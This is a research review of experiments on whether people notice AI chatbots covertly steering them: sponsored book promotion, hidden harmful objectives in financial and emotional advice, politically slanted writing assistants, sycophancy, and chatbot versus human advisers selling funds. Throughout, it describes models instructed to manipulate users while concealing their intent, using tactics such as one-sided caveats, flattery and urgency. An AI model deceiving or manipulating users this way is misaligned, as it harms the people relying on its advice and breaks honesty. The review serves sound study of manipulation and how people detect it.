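In the concealed condition, the two parts of the score gave different results. People reported bias only 4 points more often than under chat placement, a difference that could be due to chance. But their picks were much more accurate (68.0% against 37.6%), so a few participants had noticed what the chatbot was doing.

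### How the chatbots steered people

Much of the steering came from the models describing the other books more blandly and with more caveats. They used superlatives or emotional language for the sponsored book 96 percentage points more often than for the others, tied it to the participant's stated tastes 65 points more often, and wrote an average of 67 more words about it.

Of these tactics, Salvi and colleagues found that caveats about the other books were most strongly linked to a sponsored choice. All else being equal, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the model hedged about every alternative and never about the sponsored book than if it hedged evenly. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 points for personalisation. Superlatives showed no clear link, but the models used them so consistently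 that there was little variation to analyse.

These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics during the conversation. A hesitant participant who asked many questions might have led the model to give more caveats and also been easier to sway.

Models that had to conceal their intent steered less. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, the gap in personalisation halved, and the extra length fell to 29 words. The gap in caveats shrank less, from 55 points to 38. The measured differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90% of the difference in choices between open and concealed persuasion. The models seem to have avoided notice largely by holding back, rather than by finding a cleverer technique that worked equally well.

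### Why one conversation reveals so little

The researchers could measure the slant because they had 1,207 conversations in which the book the model promoted was chosen at random. A user sees only one conversation, in which the model recommends one book more warmly than the other four. An honest adviser would do the same whenever one book suited the user best.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a tense thriller. It says that one book is exactly what they're looking for and that another takes a while to get going. Both comments sound helpful. To recognise them as biased, the person would have to know that the second book is just as tense, and someone who knew that would hardly need the advice. The caveats are especially hard to catch because they look like candour. We tend to trust shop assistants more when they admit that a product has faults, and it's easy to overlook that they only admit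 faults in products they aren't trying to sell.

Detection may have been harder in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than in daily life, where a shopper can read reviews or ask a second chatbot the same question. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up on the web and gave them no tool that exposed the uneven descriptions. But all the participants had told the recruitment platform that they were willing to join studies involving deception, which may have made them more alert than the average shopper. The experiment also had no paid human salesperson, so it can't show whether people would have caught one more easily.

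### A label and a warning

Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosure would reduce the chatbot's influence. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a reduction of 15 points and also with a small increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that labels are useless. But labels are unlikely to remove most of the effect, since even a 15-point reduction would leave the share well above the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot presented them without persuasion.

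Disclosure raised the detection score to 35.1%, the highest of any condition, but 60% of people who had been warned and had seen the labels still said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to how the chatbot argued.

The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. Someone who sees a clearly labelled advertisement may not call it "bias", because nobody has hidden anything from them. If so, more than 39.9% of people knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books. The survey question can't separate people who missed the promotion from people who saw it and considered it fair.

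Participants' choices after the experiment favour the researchers' explanation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they made this choice again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. The share who kept the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled condition, about as much as under open and concealed persuasion (5.2 points each). If the labels had already told people everything important, learning this afterwards should have changed fewer minds.

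When sponsored books were labeled, the models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign that a book was especially good or relevant. Because participants got the warning and the labels together, the experiment doesn't show which of the two improved detection.

### Differences between the five models

This table gives the share of participants who chose a sponsored book with each model:

| Model | Chat placement | Open persuasion | Labelled | Concealed |
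|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7% | 47.6% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 25.9% | 64.2% | 52.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 62.5% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.0% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 48.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly within any condition. Salvi and colleagues conclude that current frontier models in general can persuade shoppers. The open persuasion column supports this, as even the least persuasive model was far above the 20% expected by chance.

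A larger experiment might well find that some models are much better than others at persuading people discreetly. Each group had only about 80 people, so most of these percentages could be off by around 10 points in either direction. In the concealed condition, the models ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did barely better than when it had no instruction to persuade. The comparison also covers only what people chose, so it can't show whether the more persuasive models' persuasion was harder to notice.

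### Was there anything to detect?

One objection is that the chatbot in this experiment did little harm, and that people didn't notice its goal because it rarely conflicted with their own. The sponsored book was always one of the five closest matches to the participant's request. Somebody who wanted a historical novel and ended up with the sponsored one still got a historical novel, probably a good one, since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites.

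The participants' own judgments fit this. In every condition, they were about equally confident that their book suited them, averaging between 3.76 and 3.85 out of 5. They also kept the book instead of the dollar about as often after open persuasion (37.6%) as after an ordinary search (33.1%).

But some participants who had kept their book gave it up when they learned about the promotion. Under open persuasion, 26 of roughly 150 did so, or about one in six, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search condition. The hidden promotion was relevant to this minority's decision, and they would have wanted to know about it.

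Other experiments can test the objection. If people overlook steering because it's harmless, they should notice it far more often when the adviser steers them towards something bad.

### Harmful aims in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* compared harmful and benign hidden objectives. Participants chose an everyday question they might ask a chatbot about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

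Some participants talked to a neutral assistant. The researchers told GPT-4o to secretly steer the others toward an objective. The harmful objectives included making a lonely user emotionally dependent on the chatbot, drawing out unnecessary personal details, and encouraging spending. Each had a benign counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline.

Advisers with harmful objectives moved participants' beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while those with benign objectives had no reliable effect, with average shifts of −2.8 and −0.4 points. The researchers suggest that the benign advisers had little room to change beliefs because many people already agreed with their statements, so the difference doesn't show that harmful advice is inherently more convincing. But the size of the harmful advisers' effect suggests that participants didn't recognise and discount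 their advice.

That is only indirect evidence about whether people notice a hidden motive, because they can be suspicious of an adviser and still be influenced. Participants did rate how manipulative their conversational partner was, but the analyses used change in belief as the main outcome. The study is therefore much better evidence that advisers with hidden objectives can change people's beliefs than that people fail to notice those objectives.

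Two trained annotators read 17 of the conversations and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the model pursued a hidden incentive. Conversations with a hidden objective averaged 4.5 and neutral ones 1.4. The annotators largely agreed on these ratings, but much less on which tactic a given reply used. The signs of a hidden objective were therefore visible in the text, at least to a trained reader whose only task was to look for them. A participant worried about money or a friendship may pay less attention to those signs. But 17 conversations is a very small sample, and the annotators may have had a clearer idea of what to look for than any user could.

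The study also tested whether personal data made the chatbot more persuasive, by giving it a profile of half the participants with their demographics, personality scores and values. The profile made no significant difference. When given a harmful objective, the chatbot shifted beliefs by 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. This is compatible with the link between personalisation and sponsored choices in the book experiment, because personalisation there meant referring to tastes the participant had just mentioned, which requires no profile. If a model can tailor its advice well enough from the conversation alone, withholding personal data from it offers users little protection.

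In a smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants, beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 with GPT-4o. These averages measure the size of the change but not its direction, and they include neutral conversations, so they don't show that Gemini steered people as well as GPT-4o did.

### Harmful financial and emotional advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, by recording both what participants chose and whether they mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker or weight-loss pills, or emotional, such as a conflict with friends. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that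 didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for more than ten turns, and rated them again. One chatbot was neutral. A second had a hidden objective to steer people towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of objective plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and urgency.

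| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective). The figures in the table come from the paper's results section, where the full breakdown adds up to 100%.

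The manipulative chatbots also made people less likely to choose the best option. In financial decisions, people chose it 55% of the time after talking to the neutral chatbot, compared with 29% after talking to either manipulative one. The chatbot given a list of tactics caused no more harmful switches than the one given only a goal and an instruction to pursue it covertly.

Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the group, nevertheless found the manipulative chatbots helpful, compared with 87% to 97.5% for the neutral one. For financial decisions, the percentages who called the chatbot with tactics helpful and who mentioned its influence add up to more than 100, so a few participants did both. An adviser can be pleasant and useful in most respects while steering people on one point, so asking whether it was helpful is a poor way to measure detection.

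#### Does harm make steering easier to notice?

Sabour and colleagues counted only participants who brought up an ulterior motive themselves in their feedback. This is a much stricter standard than asking them whether the chatbot had one, because someone who had a vague suspicion but didn't write it down counts as having noticed nothing. These participants may therefore have noticed more than the book buyers did, even though the measured rate was no higher.

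The neutral chatbot provides a false-alarm rate, which the book experiment lacks. Nobody in the financial group accused it of an ulterior motive, and almost nobody did in the emotional group. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, d′ for the financial decisions is about 1.1 for the chatbot with only a hidden objective and 1.7 for the one that also had tactics. For the emotional decisions, the corresponding values are about 0.6 and 0.7. The rough estimate for open persuasion in the book experiment was 0.5.

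So the objection may be partly right. Participants seem to have distinguished harmful financial steering from honest advice better than book buyers distinguished promotion from mere placement. But these estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2% represents five people and 28.9% eleven. One false accusation against the neutral financial chatbot would have lowered the first d′ from 1.1 to about 0.8. The two experiments also differed in many ways besides harm, including the models, the length of the conversations and how the researchers measured noticing.

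The objection can't explain why so many people missed the harmful steering. In every manipulated group, more than 70% of participants mentioned no ulterior motive, even though the chatbot was arguing for options the researchers had designed to be bad for them. Most participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trip-planning experiment also flagged none of the scripted dark patterns.

One reason may be that the harm isn't always apparent when people get the advice. In a conversation, a product that doesn't exist looks like any other, and the buyer finds out only when it fails to arrive. Venting to a friend can feel like a sensible response to a bad day. The participants also had no money or friendship of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real decision.

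Participants found manipulation harder to detect in emotional conversations than in financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the chatbots in emotional conversations reinforced harmful tendencies people already had, and people have little reason to suspect an adviser who agrees with them. But their figures only weakly support this, because people were more likely to stick with a harmful choice after talking to the neutral chatbot (37.6%) than after talking to a manipulative one (25.2% and 26.8%). The chatbots' tactics may also explain the difference. In emotional conversations, 46% of the third chatbot's replies tried to make the participant feel good, compared with 30% in financial ones, where it more often changed the subject, made excuses for an option or created urgency. It rarely invented information in either (2% and 4% of replies), so participants looking for lies would have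 found few, and would have had to be suspicious of the chatbot's kindness to detect the manipulation.

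## Do people notice flattery and political slant in ordinary AI answers?

People often don't notice flattery or political slant in AI answers. In one experiment, about half the participants recognised a chatbot's political bias, and far fewer recognised the slant of software that suggested sentences as they typed. With flattery, people can usually tell that an adviser agrees with them, but they rarely think less of it for agreeing.

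A model can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone planning it, just as it can become sycophantic through training. Researchers who test whether users notice a political slant usually build it in themselves, so that they know its direction. Their models were probably more slanted than everyday assistants, which should have made the slant easier to notice.

### Writing assistants with opinions

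In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested an assistant that finishes people's sentences. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

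People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Haste explains only part of the assistants' influence on the writing, because people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also wrote more in line with the assistant's view.

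Outside raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side, yet most participants agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of participants who agreed with that side noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion.

These percentages are rough. The question covered two qualities at once, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible might have agreed with it. Jakesch and colleagues also estimated people's earlier opinions from what they remembered after writing, so some of those counted as sharing the assistant's view may have adopted it during the task.

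*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, four of the same researchers and other colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured testing. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone don't account for the effect.

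The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had measured the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individual people's views shift towards the model's side. The views of people who wrote without AI suggestions did not shift. Roughly three quarters of the people who had AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

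#### Did warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. People who have been warned know that the suggestions lean one way, but they can still read them while working out what to say. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards, which could also happen to writers who were warned.

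Other warnings have had an effect, though not necessarily by helping people detect slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and they were harder to persuade. Since the arguments they resisted were supposed to be true, the study shows that the warning made people more suspicious but doesn't show that they could recognise slant.

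In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) got a more useful result with medical decisions: participants followed fewer of an AI system's incorrect suggestions when the researchers emphasised its risk of error than when they emphasised its accuracy. People may be able to check a medical suggestion against the case in front of them, whereas a one-sided argument about the death penalty may contain no errors for them to find.

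### Chatbots with a political lean

Users might spot a political lean more easily in a conversation, where they can ask questions and push back. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants asked it about obscure political issues, such as covenant marriage, a legal form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a city mayor dividing money among four public services and discussed their plan with the chatbot.

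The biased chatbots moved people even against their own party's position. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

When the researchers asked people who had used a biased version of the model whether it had been biased, 54% said it probably or definitely had. The figure was the same for Democrats and Republicans. It is much higher than the share who noticed a chatbot openly promoting books, perhaps because Americans know roughly what each party wants.

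But 54% may overstate how well people detected the lean, because the analysis left out the neutral group's answers to this question, which would have shown how often people reported a lean that wasn't there. The neutral version was also an imperfect baseline. On topics that liberals usually support, it moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, possibly because they had no settled opinion on issues they had barely heard of.

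Participants who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that recognition offers no protection. Only about 100 people recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues caution that the analysis may have been too small to detect a difference. People also weren't randomly assigned to recognise it, so those who did may already have differed from the others.

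The chatbots' choice of emphasis helps explain why nearly half the participants missed the political slant. All three versions, including the neutral one, relied mostly on the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, so a user watching for a pushy manner would have noticed little difference between them. When discussing the budget, the conservative version talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality.

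### Why disagreement is a poor cue

In the social media experiment, people whose opinion the assistant contradicted were three times as likely to notice its slant as people whose opinion it supported. The assistants were equally opinionated in both groups, so people seem to have judged balance partly by how much the suggestions differed from their own views.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 young adults about manipulative chatbot replies in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. One participant objected to an answer about an election that put one party in a bad light, but said that if she had been on the other side, she would "be happy and believe it and tell people".

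Disagreement also causes false alarms, because an honest adviser has to contradict a user who is mistaken. Suppose a user calls an answer biased whenever it contradicts them. If half of the slanted answers and half of the honest ones contradict the user, they flag 50% of each, and d′ is 0. This rule works even worse with a sycophantic model, whose slanted answers never contradict the user. It catches none of those answers and still flags half of the honest ones, so the user would do better by reversing every judgment.

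Real users don't rely on this one cue, and most people the writing assistant contradicted didn't complain that it was unbalanced. But a general impression of bias may not help much either, since participants in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments rated the misleading and truthful models about equally biased.

### Flattery and agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had voted that all of these posters were at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

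Cheng and colleagues use the term *social sycophancy* for a model affirming a person's actions or self-image, not just their claims. A user who asks about a quarrel with a friend has no correct answer to check the reply against, so they can't easily tell from a single reply whether the support is deserved.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those given a non-sycophantic one. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read replies to imaginary conflicts gave similar results.

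The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. This slant by omission is hard to notice because someone upset about a quarrel may not be thinking about the other side either. But the high ratings don't prove that participants missed the flattery, since they may have noticed it and liked it.

#### Do people treat agreement as a sign of honesty?

The Reddit comparison may exaggerate the gap between models and people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that Reddit users are expected to be argumentative. For a fairer comparison, they had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some not at all.

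The model still agreed with people more often, affirming what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed the difference. On a 7-point scale of how far the adviser had agreed with and reassured them, they gave the model 5.68 and human advisers 4.81. They also found the model more trustworthy.

Participants found advisers less manipulative the more the advisers had agreed with them, with a correlation of −0.41 for the model and −0.40 for human advisers. People therefore seem to treat agreement as a reason not to suspect an adviser. But Maier and colleagues didn't assign advisers to be more or less sycophantic, so people who enjoyed the conversation may have given better ratings on everything. Suspicion was also low throughout, with the model scoring 1.41 out of 5 for manipulation, and the researchers had truthfully told everyone that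 the study involved no deception.

This experiment gives less support to the idea that people mistake an agreeable AI for an objective one. Participants also rated how rational their adviser was, on a scale that included objectivity. These ratings barely correlated with agreement for the model (0.11, not statistically significant), compared with a correlation of 0.27 for human advisers. Participants who rated the model as more rational also tended to rate it as less manipulative (−0.40), but there was almost no such correlation for human advisers (−0.04). Seeming rational may therefore reduce people's suspicion of manipulation more for an AI than for a human adviser.

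None of this clearly changed what people gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not significant. The model's advice could still have reduced donations by about £10, given the data. The lack of a clear effect isn't evidence that people resisted the flattery, because an adviser who approves of a plan gives people no reason to change it. Participants' initial intended donations strongly predicted their final donations.

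The model's recommendations also moved towards what people wanted. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Participants couldn't have detected this shift from their own conversation.

### What makes people suspicious

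Shi and colleagues studied which cues people do notice. They interviewed regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, who read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one to the same message. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. This question strongly prompted participants to look for manipulation, and they could see what was unusual about the manipulative reply by comparing it with the neutral one.

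Unrequested product links were among the most obvious cues. In one scenario, a user asked what colour of light would help them sleep, and the chatbot added a list of lamps with prices. Of the 34 interviewees, 31 recognised this as manipulative. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had asked for a recommendation, which seems to make promotion harder to notice.

Chatbots also aroused suspicion when they broke social rules. A false claim to be a licensed counsellor alerted 29 people. Others became wary when a chatbot suddenly asked about their private life, or when it drew conclusions from personal details they had mentioned earlier. But one man didn't call an intimate question manipulative, even though he said it had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable.

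Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised excessive flattery. Some participants noticed the praise came without reasons, while others took it for ordinary politeness. Participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' monitored conversation also rarely flagged sycophantic replies. Long-winded answers that drew out the conversation were similarly hard to recognise (19 of 34), because they can seem thorough.

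Shi and colleagues found that people missed the manipulation mainly because it matched what they expected of a chatbot, because they were concentrating on getting their answer, or because they trusted the system more than their own judgment. A woman who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5 said she would believe a chatbot that placed her intelligence in the top one or two per cent. People who noticed the manipulation didn't always object to it, and one interviewee described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

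In the scenario closest to sycophancy as researchers usually define it, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply praised their courage. One woman found this heart-warming until she read the neutral reply, which urged the user to speak to a healthcare provider. She then put herself in the user's place and asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" Someone using a chatbot at home would normally have no second reply to compare with the first.

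## Are AI deceivers harder to catch than human ones?

The evidence doesn't show that AI deceivers are harder to catch than human ones, but people follow bad advice more often when it comes from a chatbot. In an experiment with investment funds, a chatbot talked more people into the worse fund than paid human advisers did, but it also talked more people into the better one. People seem to have trusted the chatbot more in general, but they were no worse at telling good advice from bad than they were with human advisers. Human deceivers are also hard to catch, since people can barely tell a stranger's lies from the truth.

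### How well people catch human liars

The usual benchmark comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had to tell lies from truths in real time, with no training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

Judges correctly identify 47% of lies (the hit rate) and mistake 39% of truths for lies (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.2 and a response bias, c, of about 0.2. The positive c means judges are slightly reluctant to call anything a lie. Bond and DePaulo report a "d" of roughly 0.40, but it isn't on the same scale as d′ because it compares average accuracy with how much judges differ from one another.

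Levine calls the gap between judges' accuracy on truths and on lies the *veracity effect*. Because of this gap, overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are lies. Levine and Serota (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis with this problem in mind in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 7% of messages were lies, as in Serota's figure for everyday communication, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time (0.93 × 61% + 0.07 × 47%), but they would still miss more than half of the lies. In three experiments in *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, accuracy rose steadily as the share of honest messages grew, both when judges took part in the conversation and when they only watched.

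### What makes people suspicious

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people score poorly on lies because they presume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts known facts or a warning from someone else. A suspicious listener may then look for proof, and according to the theory, people discover most lies this way, often long after hearing them. Markowitz and Levine say the two best ways to detect deception are evidence and confessions. Standard lie-detection experiments give judges neither, so the 54% measures only how well people detect lies without them.

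A trigger for suspicion doesn't entirely remove people's default of believing others. In Levine's first deception experiment, participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned toward believing what they heard. Levine (2021) notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that suspicion improves accuracy on lies but reduces it on truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

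Street disputes that people have a default at all. In his Adaptive Lie Detector account, people make informed guesses from context when a message itself reveals little. If Levine is right and the default extends to machines, people will believe a chatbot until something makes them suspicious. If Street is right, their belief will depend on how honest they expect chatbots to be, which could change as they hear more about chatbots.

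An AI adviser lacks some of the usual triggers for suspicion and alters others. It has no face or voice, but this may matter little, because *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) reports that most of the mannerisms people watch for don't indicate lying. Its fluency may matter more. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), and language models usually write competently whether or not their advice is honest. Bond and DePaulo also found that people appear deceptive when they badly want to be believed, and there is no obvious reason for a chatbot's text to show the same strain.

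An AI adviser's stake is also harder to see. Customers know that a car salesman works for the dealer and probably earns a commission. Someone using a chatbot may know which company runs it, but not whether that company has told it to promote anything. The chatbot could also slant some answers and not others.

A dishonest adviser in a small town risks their reputation if customers compare notes. A chatbot words its advice differently for each user, so two people may not realise that it pushed them toward the same product. But its conversations leave a written record, like the one Salvi and colleagues analysed, so steering by an AI may be easier to prove afterwards than a salesman's spoken pitch, though only for someone with access to the logs.

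### Chatbots and people promoting the same funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave chatbots and people the same product to sell. In their online experiment, 2,300 investors each received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods. They decided how much of it, x, to put into an index fund every time, and then chose between two providers of that fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. An investor's return was therefore

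(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth was the same with both providers, so only the fees determined which was better. Leaving growth aside, someone investing 45 units at a time would have 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units after fees with provider A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with provider B. Someone investing all 100 would have 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Provider A was always better below the break-even point of about 66.7 units, and provider B was always better above it, regardless of market growth or the investor's appetite for risk. Economists call the worse option *dominated*.

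The investors got different kinds of advice:

- 300 investors got none.
- 600 talked to a neutrally presented chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- 600 talked to the same chatbot, presented as their bank's.
- 600 talked to another participant in the role of financial adviser.
- 200 talked to somebody who reported working as a financial adviser.

The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a provider to promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider. In the bank condition, another participant played the bank and earned the same bonus. Investors in the bank and human conditions knew that their choice affected someone's bonus, but not how large it was or which provider triggered it. Investors with the neutral chatbot didn't know it was promoting anything.

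Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. The table shows how this changed with each adviser. For d′ and c, a hit means rejecting the worse provider when the adviser promoted it, and a false alarm means rejecting the better one.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
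| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share of investors who chose the better one fell by 29.3 percentage points compared with no advice. The bank's chatbot swayed more investors than lay advisers did, by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse provider and by 9.9 points when it promoted the better one. The difference between these two leads could be due to chance, so the bank's chatbot had no clear extra advantage when its advice was bad.

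Consistent with this, the d′ values are similar for all four kinds of adviser, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is in c, which shows that investors were more reluctant to reject a chatbot's recommendation than a lay person's. Someone who ignored the advice and chose as well as the unadvised investors would also have a d′ of about 0.7, so investors seem to have learned little about the quality of the advice from the conversations. They could already tell the providers apart to some extent, and then leaned toward whatever the adviser recommended, especially if the adviser was a chatbot.

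#### Financial professionals

Greubel and colleagues added the professionals because lay advisers may have been easy to outperform. When professionals promoted the worse provider, 38.4% of their investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbots had a larger lead when promoting the better provider (88.6% of their investors chose it, against 82.2% for professionals), but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

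Greubel and colleagues cautiously conclude that AI advice remains more persuasive than professional advice, but their experiment can't show whether this holds for bad advice. Only about 100 investors heard a professional promote each kind of provider, and the professionals had reported their own jobs on a recruitment platform. Professionals do give bad advice when they earn real commissions. Greubel and colleagues cite field research in which insurance agents working on commission recommended dominated products.

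#### Who was misled

The chatbots did the most harm to investors who would probably have chosen well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units at a time, 87.7% chose the better provider when they had no advice, compared with about 48% when either chatbot promoted the worse one and 70.5% when a lay adviser did.

Their good performance without advice may have been partly luck. Provider B, which had the lower final fee, was the right choice for this group, but 71.9% of the unadvised investors who put in smaller amounts also chose it, even though it was the wrong choice for them. Many people may simply have picked the lower percentage. A confident explanation of why the other fee mattered more could change their minds, and investors who hadn't done the calculation couldn't tell whether the explanation was right.

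#### Why a disclosed interest made no difference

The bank's chatbot and the neutral one had almost the same influence on investors, although Greubel and colleagues expected investors to trust the bank's less. When the chatbots promoted the worse provider, the share of investors who resisted differed by only 0.8 percentage points. Given the margin of error, disclosure could have helped by up to about nine points, but even that would leave most of the harm.

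The disclosure was a weak trigger for suspicion because it didn't identify the provider the bank wanted to sell. Investors who took it seriously still didn't know which way to correct the advice. The labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did identify the promoted product, but they had no statistically significant effect on choices either.

The experiment also doesn't show that a stake makes people discount a human adviser's advice more than a chatbot's. Every investor with a human adviser knew about the bonus, so there was no comparison group whose human adviser seemed neutral. Investors may have followed human advice less because the bonus made them distrust it, or because the advice was less convincing.

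#### Better arguments or more trust?

The conversations favour the second explanation, that human advice was less convincing. Investors usually sent only one message, whether to a chatbot or a person. Both kinds of adviser mostly discussed fees, chatbots more often (90.8% of conversations against 80.5%). Neither the types of argument nor standard measures of language style explained the chatbots' advantage.

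The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was from 1 to 9, without revealing which ones were human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the people 4.73. Adjusting for this score reduced the chatbots' lead from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the lead was 6.3 points when the analysis also adjusted for language style. GPT-5 mini may give higher ratings to its own way of arguing, since it had also written the chatbots' messages, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors may also have trusted the chatbots more because they were AI, and the experiment can't rule this out.

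Some human advisers may not have known that they were promoting the worse provider. More than a third of unadvised investors picked it, so lay advisers probably made the same mistake. GPT-5 mini identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that could work out the right answer with people who may have believed their own advice.

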